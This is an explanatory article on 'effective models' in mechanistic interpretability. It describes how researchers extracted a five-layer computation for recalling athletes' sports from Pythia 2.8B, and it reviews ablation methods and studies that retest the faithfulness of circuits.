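# Effective models: extracting a smaller computation from a pretrained transformer in order to reverse-engineer it

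## What an effective model is

An effective model is a small computation that researchers extract from a large, trained language model to find out how the large model does one particular thing. They pick a narrow task, then remove or simplify as much of the model as they can while keeping its answers nearly the same. The term in this sense comes from a Google DeepMind team that works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs internally. In December 2023 the team took Pythia 2.8B, an openly released model with 2.8 billion parameters, and reduced the computation for recalling which sport an athlete plays to five of the model's layers. The team explained the term as meaning that one can "ablate everything else in the model without substantially affecting performance", where ablating a part means overwriting its output with something uninformative.

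Why would anyone want such a thing? Reverse-engineering a network, according to Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, means breaking it into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing the hypotheses. With a whole language model the parts are very many, and a layer in the middle receives vectors whose contents nobody has catalogued and passes on vectors just as obscure. An effective model leaves fewer parts to explain, and its input and output are known. For the athletes, a representation of the name goes in and scores for three sports come out, so the open problem shrinks to how the layers in between get from one to the other. ("Fewer" is relative. Those five layers still contain about 50,000 neurons.)

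The approach assumes that the pretrained model contains a narrow computation that can be separated from the rest, which isn't guaranteed. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) suggests that a model's breadth may come from a large collection of task-specific mechanisms, in which case it should in principle be possible to extract some of them. But the breadth may instead come from a single unified algorithm, and then it may be hard to extract a narrow model that performs as well as the whole on its task.

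### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a table called the embedding assigns a vector to each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description of the next steps that the rest of this subject relies on. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Every layer adds its output to the stream and nothing else changes it, so at any depth it is the embedding plus the sum of all outputs so far. A researcher can therefore remove or replace one layer's contribution and still run the rest of the model.

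Attention layers move information between positions. Each consists of several heads that work in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently. At position i, a head adds

h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j

where x_j is the residual stream at position j. The numbers A_ij make up the attention pattern, the weights with which the head reads from each earlier position. They come from comparing the vectors at the two positions, so they change with every prompt. The matrix W_O W_V is the OV map. It fixes what the head adds to the stream given what it has read, and it is the same for every prompt. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two things are separable, and much of what follows depends on it: hold A constant and the whole head becomes a linear map.

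An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. The numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions. The non-linearity matters for tasks like recalling facts about people. A model should connect "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" with basketball but not "Michael Duncan", and no sum of separate contributions from the first name and surname can do that. In the standard design, the attention layer's output feeds into the MLP layer, whereas in Pythia both layers take the same input in parallel.

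Before a layer processes the vector it takes from the stream, normalisation divides that vector by a measure of its size. This complicates removing parts, because taking out one contribution changes the scale and therefore how strongly all the others affect later layers. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers, just an embedding and unembedding, can at best approximate how often each token follows each other token, as "Obama" follows "Barack".

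### Removing, rerouting, holding still and reading off

Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current prompt. Zero ablation uses zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a stated set of prompts, which keeps what the component contributes on every prompt and removes what is specific to the current one. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another prompt chosen at random, such as one about a different athlete.

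Most ablation experiments remove one part of a model to test whether a behaviour depends on it. Extraction instead removes everything except a chosen subset and tests whether the behaviour remains. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, does this in the simplest way, by setting every component outside the hypothesised subset to zero.

Overwriting a component's output normally affects everything downstream of it. Path patching confines the change to one route, so one later component receives the substitute value and the rest receive the original. Google DeepMind used it to find which attention heads act directly on the logits, by patching only the connection from each head to the unembedding.

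Freezing means holding a quantity that normally depends on the prompt at a fixed value. For example, *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) records all the attention patterns while running a prompt, then ablates a head on a second run that reuses those patterns, so that the ablation can't change which positions later heads attend to. A more drastic kind of freezing uses one average pattern for all prompts.

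A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts a property, such as an athlete's sport, from the residual stream. Researchers can train one on labelled examples, or derive its weights from the model by multiplying a head's OV map by the unembedding vectors of the possible answers. If a trained probe succeeds, the residual stream contains the information in linear form, but the model may not use it.

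### The definition

This definition makes the 2023 usage exact. Let M be the original model, D a probability distribution over prompts, and Y a short list of permitted answer tokens. Let M_Y(x) be the probabilities M gives to the tokens in Y on prompt x, rescaled to sum to one. Let E be a function that takes a prompt from D and returns probabilities over Y. E is an effective model of M on this task if it meets two conditions.

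The first concerns what E consists of. Its maker may keep a part of M with the weights unchanged, ablate it, freeze it, or summarise it, that is, replace it with a simpler function derived from M's weights or fitted to M's activations. The second condition is agreement:

average over x from D of d(M_Y(x), E(x)) ≤ ε

Here d measures disagreement on one prompt. It might be 0 when the two models' top answers match and 1 when they differ, or it might be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The number ε is the most disagreement the researcher will accept. In the athlete example, E was right 86% of the time on a set of people filtered to those whose sport Pythia got right. E's accuracy on that set is therefore also its rate of agreement with Pythia, so ε was about 0.14.

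The definition covers only prompts in D. A table listing M's answer to each of those prompts would agree with M perfectly, but it would be useless because it leaves no computation to study. So E has to retain a good deal of M's own computation, and how much is a judgement that depends on which part of M one hopes to understand.

The agreement condition compares E with M, so a close match to something other than M doesn't satisfy it. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) reports that, in models of various sizes, a subset of roughly 10 million of the original parameters is enough to closely reproduce predictions based on the frequencies of adjacent token pairs (with a correlation above 0.95 in the improbability assigned to each next token). But the full model usually predicts better than a table of pair frequencies, so matching that table doesn't make the subnetwork an effective model of the full one.

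### Circuits, students, toys and pruned networks

Circuits are the closest concept to effective models, and the two often overlap. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph of model components causally responsible for a particular behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit inside the full model. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) extracts circuits for single classes from image-recognition transformers, mean-ablates everything else, and notes that this evaluates a circuit "inside its model rather than as a standalone subnetwork". Each normalisation step in Zhang's set-up divides by at least the scale that the full model computes on the same image, so running the circuit requires running the full model. A good test is therefore whether the extracted part still gives an answer after the rest of the model is deleted. An effective model does, and so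 does a circuit under ordinary mean ablation once the averages are stored as constants. A circuit under resample ablation fails the test because every run needs activations from another prompt.

Two results from 2026 suggest caution about what we can learn from a list of parts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablating one task's circuit of whole components damaged an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit. Dutta and Gurevych (2026) kept the task fixed (copying a sequence) and varied only how common the tokens were. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models and found differences in structure that corresponded to no difference in function. The same caution applies to effective models, because they also start from a choice of parts.

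A distilled student is a new network trained to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher, usually by minimising the KL divergence between their output distributions. Michaud and colleagues trained small students this way on Python code, with Llama 3.1 8B as the teacher. A student's weights come from its own training run, so even a student that imitates its teacher perfectly may compute its answers differently.

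Toy models drop the teacher too. A researcher trains a tiny network from scratch on the task alone and takes it apart. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, did this for a favourite task of the field: given "When John and Mary ... John gave ... to", supply "Mary". The toy version strips the sentence down to a start marker, two names, a repeat of one of them, a separator, and then the name that did not recur. With six names there are 60 possible sequences. A one-layer transformer with a single attention head, no MLP layers and no normalisation put about 50% on each of the two names. With two heads it reached 100% accuracy, and Adhikari could see roughly how. One head adds something close to the sum of the two names' vectors. The other adds something close to the right name minus the wrong one. The wrong name cancels:

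(right + wrong) + (right − wrong) = 2 × right

This explanation is approximate because the second head's output also has a component along the sum, but few explanations of neural networks are much cleaner.

The toy model was made without using a pretrained model, so it shows a way the task can be done, which may not be how a pretrained model does it. Earlier work on GPT-2 small, a pretrained model from OpenAI, found several kinds of attention head passing information along a chain. Adhikari suggests that training on many tasks at once may make such circuits more complicated than the task requires. Even in the toy setting, the solution isn't unique. A two-layer network with one head per layer performed about as well using a different method, in which the second layer relies on the first layer's output. The Google DeepMind team emphasised that its five-layer model, by contrast, was "extracted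 from a pretrained language model, not trained from scratch".

Finally, engineers prune networks to make them smaller or faster, deleting weights that contribute little. A network pruned in this ordinary sense is still meant to do everything the original did, and there is no reason to expect it to be easier to understand. Zhang deleted 70% or 90% of the weights of an image classifier and retrained it to recover accuracy. The circuits for individual classes averaged 15% of all nodes in the original network, and they grew by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points with the main pruning method. Networks trained to be sparse from the start may be different. Zhang cites small language models of that kind whose circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of dense models.

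### A borderline case: training after extraction

Michaud and colleagues also pruned, but to get a model for one narrow task, predicting Python code. They deleted neurons from the MLP layers of Llama 3.2 1B, starting with those that seemed to matter least for that task. Performance on Python fell quickly, and a small amount of further training on Python restored it. The resulting model was narrow, came from a pretrained model, and did the task, which raises the question of whether it is an effective model of Llama.

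A network that is trained further after pruning is not an effective model by the definition above, because its weights have changed. It might still be evidence about the original, and Michaud and colleagues give an argument for when recovery after pruning counts as evidence. They trained small networks on puzzles that ask whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd or even, including a composite puzzle that combines several simpler ones. The composite puzzle is very hard to learn by itself. In one setting, none of 40 networks learned it within two billion samples, whereas 27 of 40 did when the simpler puzzles were included in training. But networks that had already learned the composite puzzle and were then pruned could often regain it after 1,000 training steps on composite examples alone. That is too little training to learn the task from scratch, so some of the old mechanism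 must have survived the pruning.

The inference does not transfer to Llama, where pruning neurons at random worked about as well, after moderate retraining, as pruning the ones that seemed least important. If a random selection of neurons recovers about as well, recovery can't show that the neurons chosen by importance contained the Python mechanism. Zhang gives another reason for caution, since retraining the image classifiers without any pruning changed most measures of interpretability about as much as pruning did.

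A retrained extract is better thought of as a distilled student that starts from some of the original model's weights. Anyone claiming that it preserves the original's computation should show that the retraining was too brief to teach the task from scratch, and that a random extract of the same size regains less performance from the same retraining.

The definition also allows a trained linear probe at the output end, which is a milder case. The Google DeepMind team used one for much of its project, then replaced it with one derived from the model's own weights, which it considered more principled and harder to overfit. Fitting a probe doesn't change any of the retained weights. Because the probe is linear, it can't combine first name and surname non-linearly, as the task requires, so the retained layers have to do that. The probe can still fit chance patterns in the names it was trained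 on, so it needs to be tested on other names.

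## The worked case: recalling which sport an athlete plays

The Google DeepMind team wanted to take apart a real example of superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) explains why they looked for one in factual recall. There are always more facts to learn, so a model benefits from compressing the ones it has. Facts of the same type are also easy to compress because they don't interfere with each other. For example, a model never has to produce Michael Jordan's sport and Babe Ruth's sport at the same token. The team chose athletes' sports because each possible answer applies to many people.

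### The task

The original model is Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model that could do the task competently for a large number of athletes. It has 32 layers and a residual stream 2,560 numbers wide. Every prompt contains the same worked example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by a line to complete, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The permitted answers are baseball, basketball and (American) football, each of which is a single token. The worked example uses golf so that it doesn't bias the model towards any of them.

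The team started with several thousand athletes from the Wikidata database and kept the 1,500 for whom Pythia put more than 50% probability on the right sport. The original model's accuracy on this set is therefore 100%, though the set may still include some lucky guesses.

### Where the model reads the sport

The team extracted the effective model by working backwards from the output. At the last token of the prompt, it path-patched each attention head and each MLP layer in turn. For example, in a prompt about the basketball player Tim Duncan, it replaced one head's output with that head's output for the baseball player George Brett, and passed the replacement only to the unembedding. It then measured how much the difference between the basketball and baseball logits changed.

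Only a few components had much direct effect. The strongest attention head was L16H20 (layer 16, head 20, both counted from zero). The six strongest heads read mostly from the last token of the athlete's name, and otherwise usually from a default token such as the line break. This is approximate, since some heads also read from words like "plays" and "sport". Because these heads push the logits directly towards the right sport, the residual stream at the end of the name must already contain the sport before they read it.

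The team then patched the inputs to these heads and found that the other five get much of their effect from L16H20. From the end of the prompt, L16H20 attends to the name and raises the correct sport's logit. It also acts at the name itself, where it attends to its own position and adds the sport to the residual stream for later heads to use. Its input comes mainly from the MLP layers before it. The later heads vary. L19H24, for instance, matters consistently only for baseball players, and the team didn't investigate why.

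All this suggested a drastic simplification. Once L16H20 reads the name's last token, its effect on the logits is a linear map, and the map is available from the weights:

P = U W_O W_V

Here W_O W_V is the head's OV map, and U consists of the three rows of the unembedding that belong to the three sports. P therefore has three rows of 2,560 numbers, one row per sport. For a stream vector x at the end of the name, the scores are

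s = P (x − μ)

where μ is the average of x over the athletes. This is a linear probe, and it replaces everything that happens from layer 16 on, together with every token after the name. Accuracy goes from 100% to 98%. Google DeepMind attributes at least part of the loss to the probe always reading the last token of the name. For some athletes L16H20 reads an earlier one, perhaps because four tokens of a five-token name are already enough to identify the person.

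### Why not just train a probe?

By layer 6, a logistic regression fitted to the residual stream at the end of each athlete's name predicts the sport well for names left out of the fitting. A researcher can also patch the directions the regression finds and check that the model's answers change.

A trained probe, however, overfits easily. In one experiment the team trained on 80% of the names, at most 1,200 of the 1,500 athletes, and tested on the rest. The probe works in a space of 2,560 dimensions, and with more dimensions than examples a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Its accuracy on the training names is therefore uninformative, and those names can't be used for later analysis. The test sets are also small. Google DeepMind repeated the split ten times, training a new probe each time, because the results were noisy.

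The probe made from weights largely avoids this. Only μ and the choice of head need to be fitted, so every athlete can serve as a test case. Its scores also have a definite meaning in the original model, because they are what L16H20 would contribute to the three logits if it read this position, leaving aside normalisation and a constant.

Patching first, as the team did, leaves only a handful of candidate heads. One could instead skip patching, build a probe from every head in the model and keep the most accurate, but Pythia 2.8B has 1,024 heads, so the best probe may be accurate partly by luck. A subtler problem is that a head that copies whatever token it reads yields a good probe for the token's identity whether or not the head has any role in the task.

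Google DeepMind defends trained probes as the faster option, which seems right for this project. The project aimed to explain how early MLP layers turn an athlete's name into a sport. A trained probe is enough to show that they have done so by layer 6, even if it doesn't show how the later heads use the result.

### Dropping the context and the later attention

The probe from L16H20 also works on the stream at earlier layers, if μ is the average at the same layer. Applying the probe early is equivalent to mean-ablating the layers in between, because their average outputs would be added to both x and μ and cancel. With the rest of Pythia intact, the probe is right about 90% of the time after layer 6, and its accuracy mostly levels off by around layer 8.

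To test whether Pythia looks up the sport because the prompt has just mentioned sport or does so whenever the name appears, the team ran the model on a start marker followed by only the name and applied the same probe. Accuracy fell only a little, so the team could cut every connection from the earlier text to the name.

This is a bit surprising, because the worked example had improved Pythia's performance significantly. The team guesses that the example signals that the answer should be a sport and raises the logits of all sports together, without affecting which sport's logit is highest. Without the example, Pythia 2.8B tends to continue with "his" or "her". The start marker has to stay because language models often give the first token of a text an extremely large vector and treat it unusually. If the prompt began with "George", this would distort the vector for the first name.

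Attention can't be removed entirely. For most athletes the last token alone doesn't determine the sport, so attention has to bring the first name to the surname's position. This transfer happens early. Ablating the attention heads of layer 0 or layer 1 had a catastrophic effect on recall, whereas mean-ablating all attention outputs from layer 2 onwards did only slight damage to it. With those outputs fixed, no new information can arrive from other positions after layer 1, so the lookup is a stack of MLP layers working on a single vector.

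With both the context and the later attention removed, the probe from L16H20 is 94% accurate after layer 15 and 85% accurate after layer 6. Before these cuts, it was 98% and about 90% accurate at the same depths, so the cuts lower accuracy by four or five points. Stopping at layer 6 instead of layer 15 lowers it by roughly twice as much.

### Turning the name into a sum

There remain the embedding and layers 0 and 1, which prepare the vector that enters the stack. One part of them, MLP 0, has an exact replacement. Because the heads and the MLP of a layer work in parallel in Pythia, MLP 0 receives nothing from the layer-0 heads. Its input is the token's embedding alone (Pythia handles word order inside the attention heads, so the stream carries no position information at the start). The output of MLP 0 therefore depends only on which token it is given:

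T[t] = MLP₀(E[t])

where E[t] is the embedding of token t. A researcher can run MLP 0 once on each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, store the results in a table and delete the layer, and no output will change on any prompt. Nothing else in the extraction is exact in this sense. Mean ablation discards the way a component's output varies from prompt to prompt, freezing discards the variation in an attention pattern, and the probe discards whatever later layers would have done.

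MLP 1 can't be replaced by a lookup table over single tokens, because its output depends on both names. The layer-0 heads have already mixed the first name into the surname's position. The team mean-ablated MLP 1 instead. Accuracy after layer 6 fell from 85% to 81%, and accuracy after layer 15 fell from 94% to 90%.

Google DeepMind describes this as little impact, which is generous, since the error rate at layer 6 rises from 15% to 19%, about a quarter more mistakes. The team thinks MLP 1 helps the later heads detect that a name belongs to an athlete, and so affects whether they read from it at all. That may be right, but it can't explain the four-point rise, because the probe always reads the name, regardless of what the heads would have done. Either MLP 1 helps determine the sport itself, or the layers after it rely on its output in some other way.

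The last step applies only to athletes with two-token names, one token for the first name and one for the surname. The team froze the attention patterns in layers 0 and 1, fixing each head's attention from the surname to the first name at its average weight. Ablating MLP 1 had already reduced performance, and freezing attention reduced it only slightly further. The team suspected that longer names would allow a similar simplification but didn't pursue it.

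### The finished model

Call the first-name token f and the surname token g. Leaving out normalisation, the effective model is:

a(f) = B₀ E[f] + B₁ (E[f] + T[f])

b(g) = E[g] + T[g]

z₂ = a(f) + b(g) + c

z_{k+1} = z_k + MLP_k(z_k) + m_k, for k = 2, 3, 4, 5, 6

s = P (z₇ − μ)

The answer is the softmax of the three scores in s. The vector z_k is the stream at the surname as it enters layer k. B₀ is the sum of the OV maps of the layer-0 heads, each weighted by its average attention from surname to first name, and B₁ is the same sum for layer 1. B₁ acts on E[f] + T[f] because MLP 0 has already added its output to the stream. The constant c is the contribution of the start marker plus the average output of MLP 1. The constants m_k are the average attention outputs of the later layers.

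Now follow "Michael Jordan" through it. The model looks up a(Michael) and b(Jordan) and adds them to c. The first name has passed through B₀ and B₁ and the surname hasn't, so "Duncan" as a first name gives a different vector from "Duncan" as a surname, and the later layers can distinguish them. But z₂ contains nothing about the pair as such. Because it is a sum,

z₂(Michael Jordan) + z₂(Tim Duncan) = z₂(Michael Duncan) + z₂(Tim Jordan)

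A linear score that is high for both basketball players must therefore be high for at least one of the swapped names. When Google DeepMind trained a probe directly on these sums, the probe's accuracy on held-out names was about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing. It did better than guessing probably because some athletes' names contain a distinctive token that reveals the sport.

The two names first interact in MLP 2. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the numbers in z₂, which includes contributions from "Michael" and "Jordan", and passes the total through a non-linear function that is close to zero for clearly negative inputs. A neuron's output can therefore stay near zero for either name alone but not when they occur together. MLP 2 adds its output to the stream, MLP 3 processes the result, and so on up to MLP 6. Finally, P converts z₇ into a score for each of the three sports,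 and the model has recalled the fact correctly if the score for basketball is the highest. Because the model has no option to abstain, it would still distribute its probability over the three sports if given the name of someone who isn't an athlete.

For two-token names, this model is right 86% of the time. The previous step's model was right 81% of the time, but on a different set of athletes, and freezing attention did not improve accuracy.

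| What the team had replaced | Athletes | Accuracy after layer 6 | Accuracy after layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything from layer 16 on | all | about 90% | 98% |
| Also the earlier text, and attention from layer 2 on | all | 85% | 94% |
| Also MLP 1 | all | 81% | 90% |
| Also the attention patterns of layers 0 and 1 | two-token names only | 86% | – |

Testing the result on longer names means settling for less detail. AutoCircuit's *Sports players official* is a page of code that lists the circuit connection by connection, so the circuit can be retested under other kinds of ablation. It uses three-token names because there are more of them. It can't use the sum of two name vectors, so it keeps all the heads of the first two layers and the connections between them. It also includes L16H20 and five later heads, which the effective model replaces with P. The code comments describe the exact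 set of connections as "somewhat ambiguous" because the original work concentrated on probing.

### Why accuracy, and why layer 6

Google DeepMind would normally judge a reduced model by its loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the right answer. It used accuracy instead because it expected the heads after L16H20 mostly to amplify that head's output. Suppose the scores for basketball (the right answer), baseball and football are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives 67%, 24% and 9%. If later heads triple the scores to 6, 3 and 0, the probabilities become roughly 95%, 5% and 0.2%, and the loss drops from 0.41 to 0.05, but basketball is the top answer either way. A reduced model without the amplifying heads would therefore have a poor loss even though it would identify just as many sports correctly.

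The drawback is that accuracy changes only when a wrong answer overtakes the right one, so a component can do a lot of damage before accuracy falls. When the Google DeepMind team later ablated connections between the MLP layers, loss and KL divergence changed much more than accuracy did.

The choice of layer 6 is more arbitrary. The team writes that it could have stopped at almost any layer from 4 to 15, since performance rises fairly continuously, with diminishing returns after about layer 5. The team believes the MLP layers after MLP 6 only boost attributes already present in the residual stream. Patching had shown that MLPs 8, 11 and 13 contribute strongly to what L16H20 reads, which the team also attributes to boosting.

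With context and later attention removed, accuracy rises from 85% after layer 6 to 94% after layer 15, a net gain of about 135 athletes out of 1,500. Accuracy was chosen as the measure because boosting shouldn't change it. If that holds, the later MLP layers must be doing more than boosting. They may strengthen a faint correct signal against background noise, or they may look up some athletes themselves. The team left them out for a practical reason, since including them would have meant explaining 14 MLP layers instead of five.

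### How much is left

The five MLP layers still have 51,200 neurons and about 262 million weights, a little over 9% of the original model. According to Pythia's published configuration, each layer has 10,240 neurons, with 2,560 input weights and 2,560 output weights per neuron, for a total of 52,428,800 weights. The other pieces are small by comparison. The two-token athletes draw on about 100 first names and 100 surnames, so the name vectors needed for the task contain about half a million numbers, and P has 7,680.

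The task covers 1,500 facts, each a choice among three sports. If the sports were equally common, a complete list of answers would take about 2,400 bits, or 300 bytes. The effective model has around 34 neurons and 175,000 weights for every athlete. The ratio of model size to facts is even higher for the final version, which covers only two-token names.

This is presumably because these layers do many other things. Nanda and colleagues expect that even Pythia 2.8B stores more than 50,000 facts, and the extraction removes whole layers but leaves unrelated knowledge in the layers it keeps. They count the mismatch as a weakness of their analysis. Recalling the athletes' sports uses only a small part of what the weights can do, so many different accounts of the five layers could fit the same 1,500 answers.

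Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, avoid this difficulty by constructing MLPs to store a list of facts they choose, so they know from the start what the weights are for. But they can't learn from this how a model like Pythia stores the facts it acquired in training.

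## Removing components

Removing a component from a transformer always means replacing its output with some other value. Later layers work on the sum of everything that earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, so leaving one output out of the sum is the same as replacing it with zeros. In the athlete model, Google DeepMind mostly used averages, which appear in the equations as the constants c and m_k. Other values would have produced a different model, possibly one that couldn't recall athletes' sports.

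### One component, three answers

Suppose a component outputs a single number a, which is 8 on half of the prompts in a task and 4 on the other half. A later neuron adds 2, which the rest of the model supplies on every prompt, subtracts 7, and replaces any negative result with zero:

n = max(0, a + 2 − 7)

In the original model, n is 3 on the first half of the prompts and 0 on the second. Now take a prompt from the first half and ablate the component. With zero ablation a becomes 0, and n is 0 too. With mean ablation a becomes 6, the average of 8 and 4, and n is 1. With resample ablation a comes from a randomly chosen prompt, so n is 3 half of the time and 0 the other half, which averages 1.5. (Mean and resample ablation differ here only because the neuron is non-linear. If it let negative numbers through, resample ablation would average 1 as well.)

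We can write a as 6 + 2 on one half of the prompts and 6 − 2 on the other. Zero ablation removes both terms. Mean ablation removes the ±2 and leaves the 6. Resample ablation also leaves the 6 but replaces the ±2 with that of another prompt. The neuron outputs nothing unless a exceeds 5, so the 6 is essential even though it carries no information about any particular prompt.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, count this as an advantage of mean and resample ablation. Both methods keep the model's activations closer to their usual range and let a researcher isolate a precise task while ignoring, for instance, generic grammar. The drawback for an effective model is that it inherits whatever is constant across the task. Every prompt in the athlete task is about a well-known athlete, so the average attention outputs m_k may contain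 a signal that the name belongs to an athlete, and the MLP layers may depend on that signal to produce a sport. If so, the effective model receives that fact as a constant instead of computing it from the name, and a list of the model's parts wouldn't reveal this.

How much information mean ablation keeps depends on which prompts the researcher averages over. An average over athletes' names keeps whatever athletes have in common, while an average over ordinary web text keeps much less. A description of a mean ablation is therefore incomplete unless it names the prompts.

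Miller and colleagues demonstrate the effect on a tiny transformer whose correct circuit is known, because a tool called Tracr compiled it from a short program. At each position, the transformer outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head in the second layer, matters only because it carries the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resample ablation leaves them intact and the connection looks unnecessary. Zero ablation removes them, so the connection must be in the circuit. Conmy and colleagues had earlier used this transformer to test three automatic search methods, which seemed to make mistakes. But the reference circuit assumed zero ablation, while the methods searched with resample ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both and made all three methods work on connections,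 each recovered the circuit perfectly.

### The best constant

If the replacement is going to be a constant anyway, one could look for the constant that does the least damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define optimal ablation this way:

a* = argmin over a of the average over x from D of L(M_A(x, a), M(x))

M(x) is the original model's output on prompt x. M_A(x, a) is its output when component A is held at the value a, and L is a measure of disagreement such as the KL divergence. No formula gives a* directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

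In the example above, with squared error as L, the best constant is 6.5. It makes n equal to 1.5 on every prompt, for an average error of 2.25. Mean ablation has an average error of 2.5, and zero and resample ablation both have 4.5.

No replacement that is independent of the prompt can give a lower average loss than a*. Let g(a) be the average loss with the component held at a. If a method draws its replacement at random, as resample ablation does, its average loss is the average of g over the values it draws, which can't be lower than the minimum, g(a*).

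The minimum is useful because ablation can hurt a model in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or put the model in a state that never came up in training. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete the same information, so any loss above the minimum must come from spoofing. Li and Janson compared these methods in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the task of completing "When John and Mary ... John gave ... to" with "Mary". For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 18% of the loss from resample ablation and 33% of the loss from mean ablation. If that is typical, most of the damage in ordinary ablation experiments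 comes from spoofing.

Li and Janson also used fitted constants, in a reduction much like the athlete model's. At the last token of a prompt, they kept GPT-2 XL's MLP layers but set the outputs of all attention layers after a chosen layer to these constants. When the chosen layer was around layer 35 of 48 or later, the loss relative to the full model was below 0.01.

Optimal ablation replaces each removed component's output with a constant vector, fitted so that the remaining parts do well. For extraction, it works best as a lenient test of whether those parts are sufficient. The constants can't carry information about a given prompt, but they might put the remaining parts in a state that the original model never enters, so a good score is weaker evidence than it looks. A bad score is quite strong evidence that something necessary was removed, because if the remaining parts fail with the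 best constants, they would fail with any others.

### Three circuits retested

The replacement value is one of six choices that define an ablation test, according to Miller and colleagues. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | layers, attention heads and MLP layers, neurons, learned features |
| What the test overwrites | a component's whole output, one connection, or a full path from input to output |
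| Replacement value | zero, mean, the value on another prompt, noise |
| Token positions | all of them, or only those the circuit specifies |
| Direction | damage a normal run, or repair a run on an altered prompt |
| Which set | the circuit, or everything outside it |

Here, a connection is what one component's output contributes to the input of one later component. A researcher can change this contribution by path patching.

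Miller and colleagues then retested three published circuits. The best known is the one for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023). It has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Roughly, some heads detect that one name occurs twice, others pass this on to the end of the sentence, and a last group copies a name to the output while avoiding the repeated one. Wang and colleagues scored the circuit by the share of the logit difference it recovers:

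100 × (F_right − F_wrong) / (M_right − M_wrong)

M is the logits of the full model, and F is the logits when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Each ablated head's output was replaced with its average over the same sentences with three unrelated names. The score was 87%.

That test ablated whole heads, which leaves every connection between the remaining heads in place, including connections outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit instead, the average score was close to 150%. This is a worse match than 87%, because the circuit's preference for the right name is now about 1.5 times as strong as the full model's. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position also lowered the score. The score rose with the number of prompts in the average, and it depended on the order in which the sentence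 mentions the two names.

The score also depends on how it is averaged across prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 80%, while averaging the two ratios, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Averaging the ratios gives a substantially higher score for their circuit. On some individual prompts the score reaches tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference is close to zero there. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while matching it on few individual prompts.

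The docstring circuit, part of a four-layer model without MLP layers, supplies the name of the next argument in a Python function's documentation. Heimersheim and Janiak, who found it, used resample ablation on whole heads and reported that the circuit was right on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. When connections were ablated instead, the circuit did significantly better under mean ablation than under resample ablation. Its score fell sharply when it was restricted to the token positions that Heimersheim and Janiak had specified. Miller and colleagues take this drop to mean that much of the computation happens at other positions.

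The athletes circuit gave the most extreme result, with 0% accuracy under resample ablation. Guessing among three sports gives 33%, which is roughly what remains after mean-ablating the entire model, so a score of zero requires information about the wrong answer. Resample ablation introduces that information because the replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport, so every part outside the circuit was computing with the wrong person. Miller and colleagues don't think this refutes Google DeepMind, which wanted to find where recall happens and not the full circuit. Ablating the circuit itself also destroyed performance under both methods, as it should if recall happens there. Still, the effective model's five layers reach 86% when everything else contributes a constant, which doesn't show whether they would still determine the answer if the other layers favored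 another sport.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task, so a set of prompts alone doesn't determine the right circuit. For indirect objects, zero ablation is appropriate if the circuit should include the components that make the model predict a name, and mean ablation is appropriate if it should include only those that affect which name the model predicts, given that a name is due.

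They therefore recommend that researchers describe the procedure exactly and consider which task they expect the circuit to do. If a circuit is made of connections, researchers should test it by ablating connections, and if it specifies token positions, they should test it at those positions. They should also report the worst case along with the average.

### Choosing what to keep

Wang et al. and Google DeepMind both chose the parts by hand, using path patching to trace a behaviour back from the output. This takes a lot of a researcher's time, but it also gives them an idea of what each part does.

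Conmy and colleagues automated the work in 2023 with a greedy search that starts from the full network and moves backwards from the output, ablating one connection at a time. If the output changes by less than a set threshold, the search leaves that connection out. The order can matter, because if two connections do the same job, the search may drop whichever it reaches first and keep the other. The search is also slow because it tests connections one by one, and a model with 13 billion parameters has almost 3.9 million of them. A faster but less accurate method uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once.

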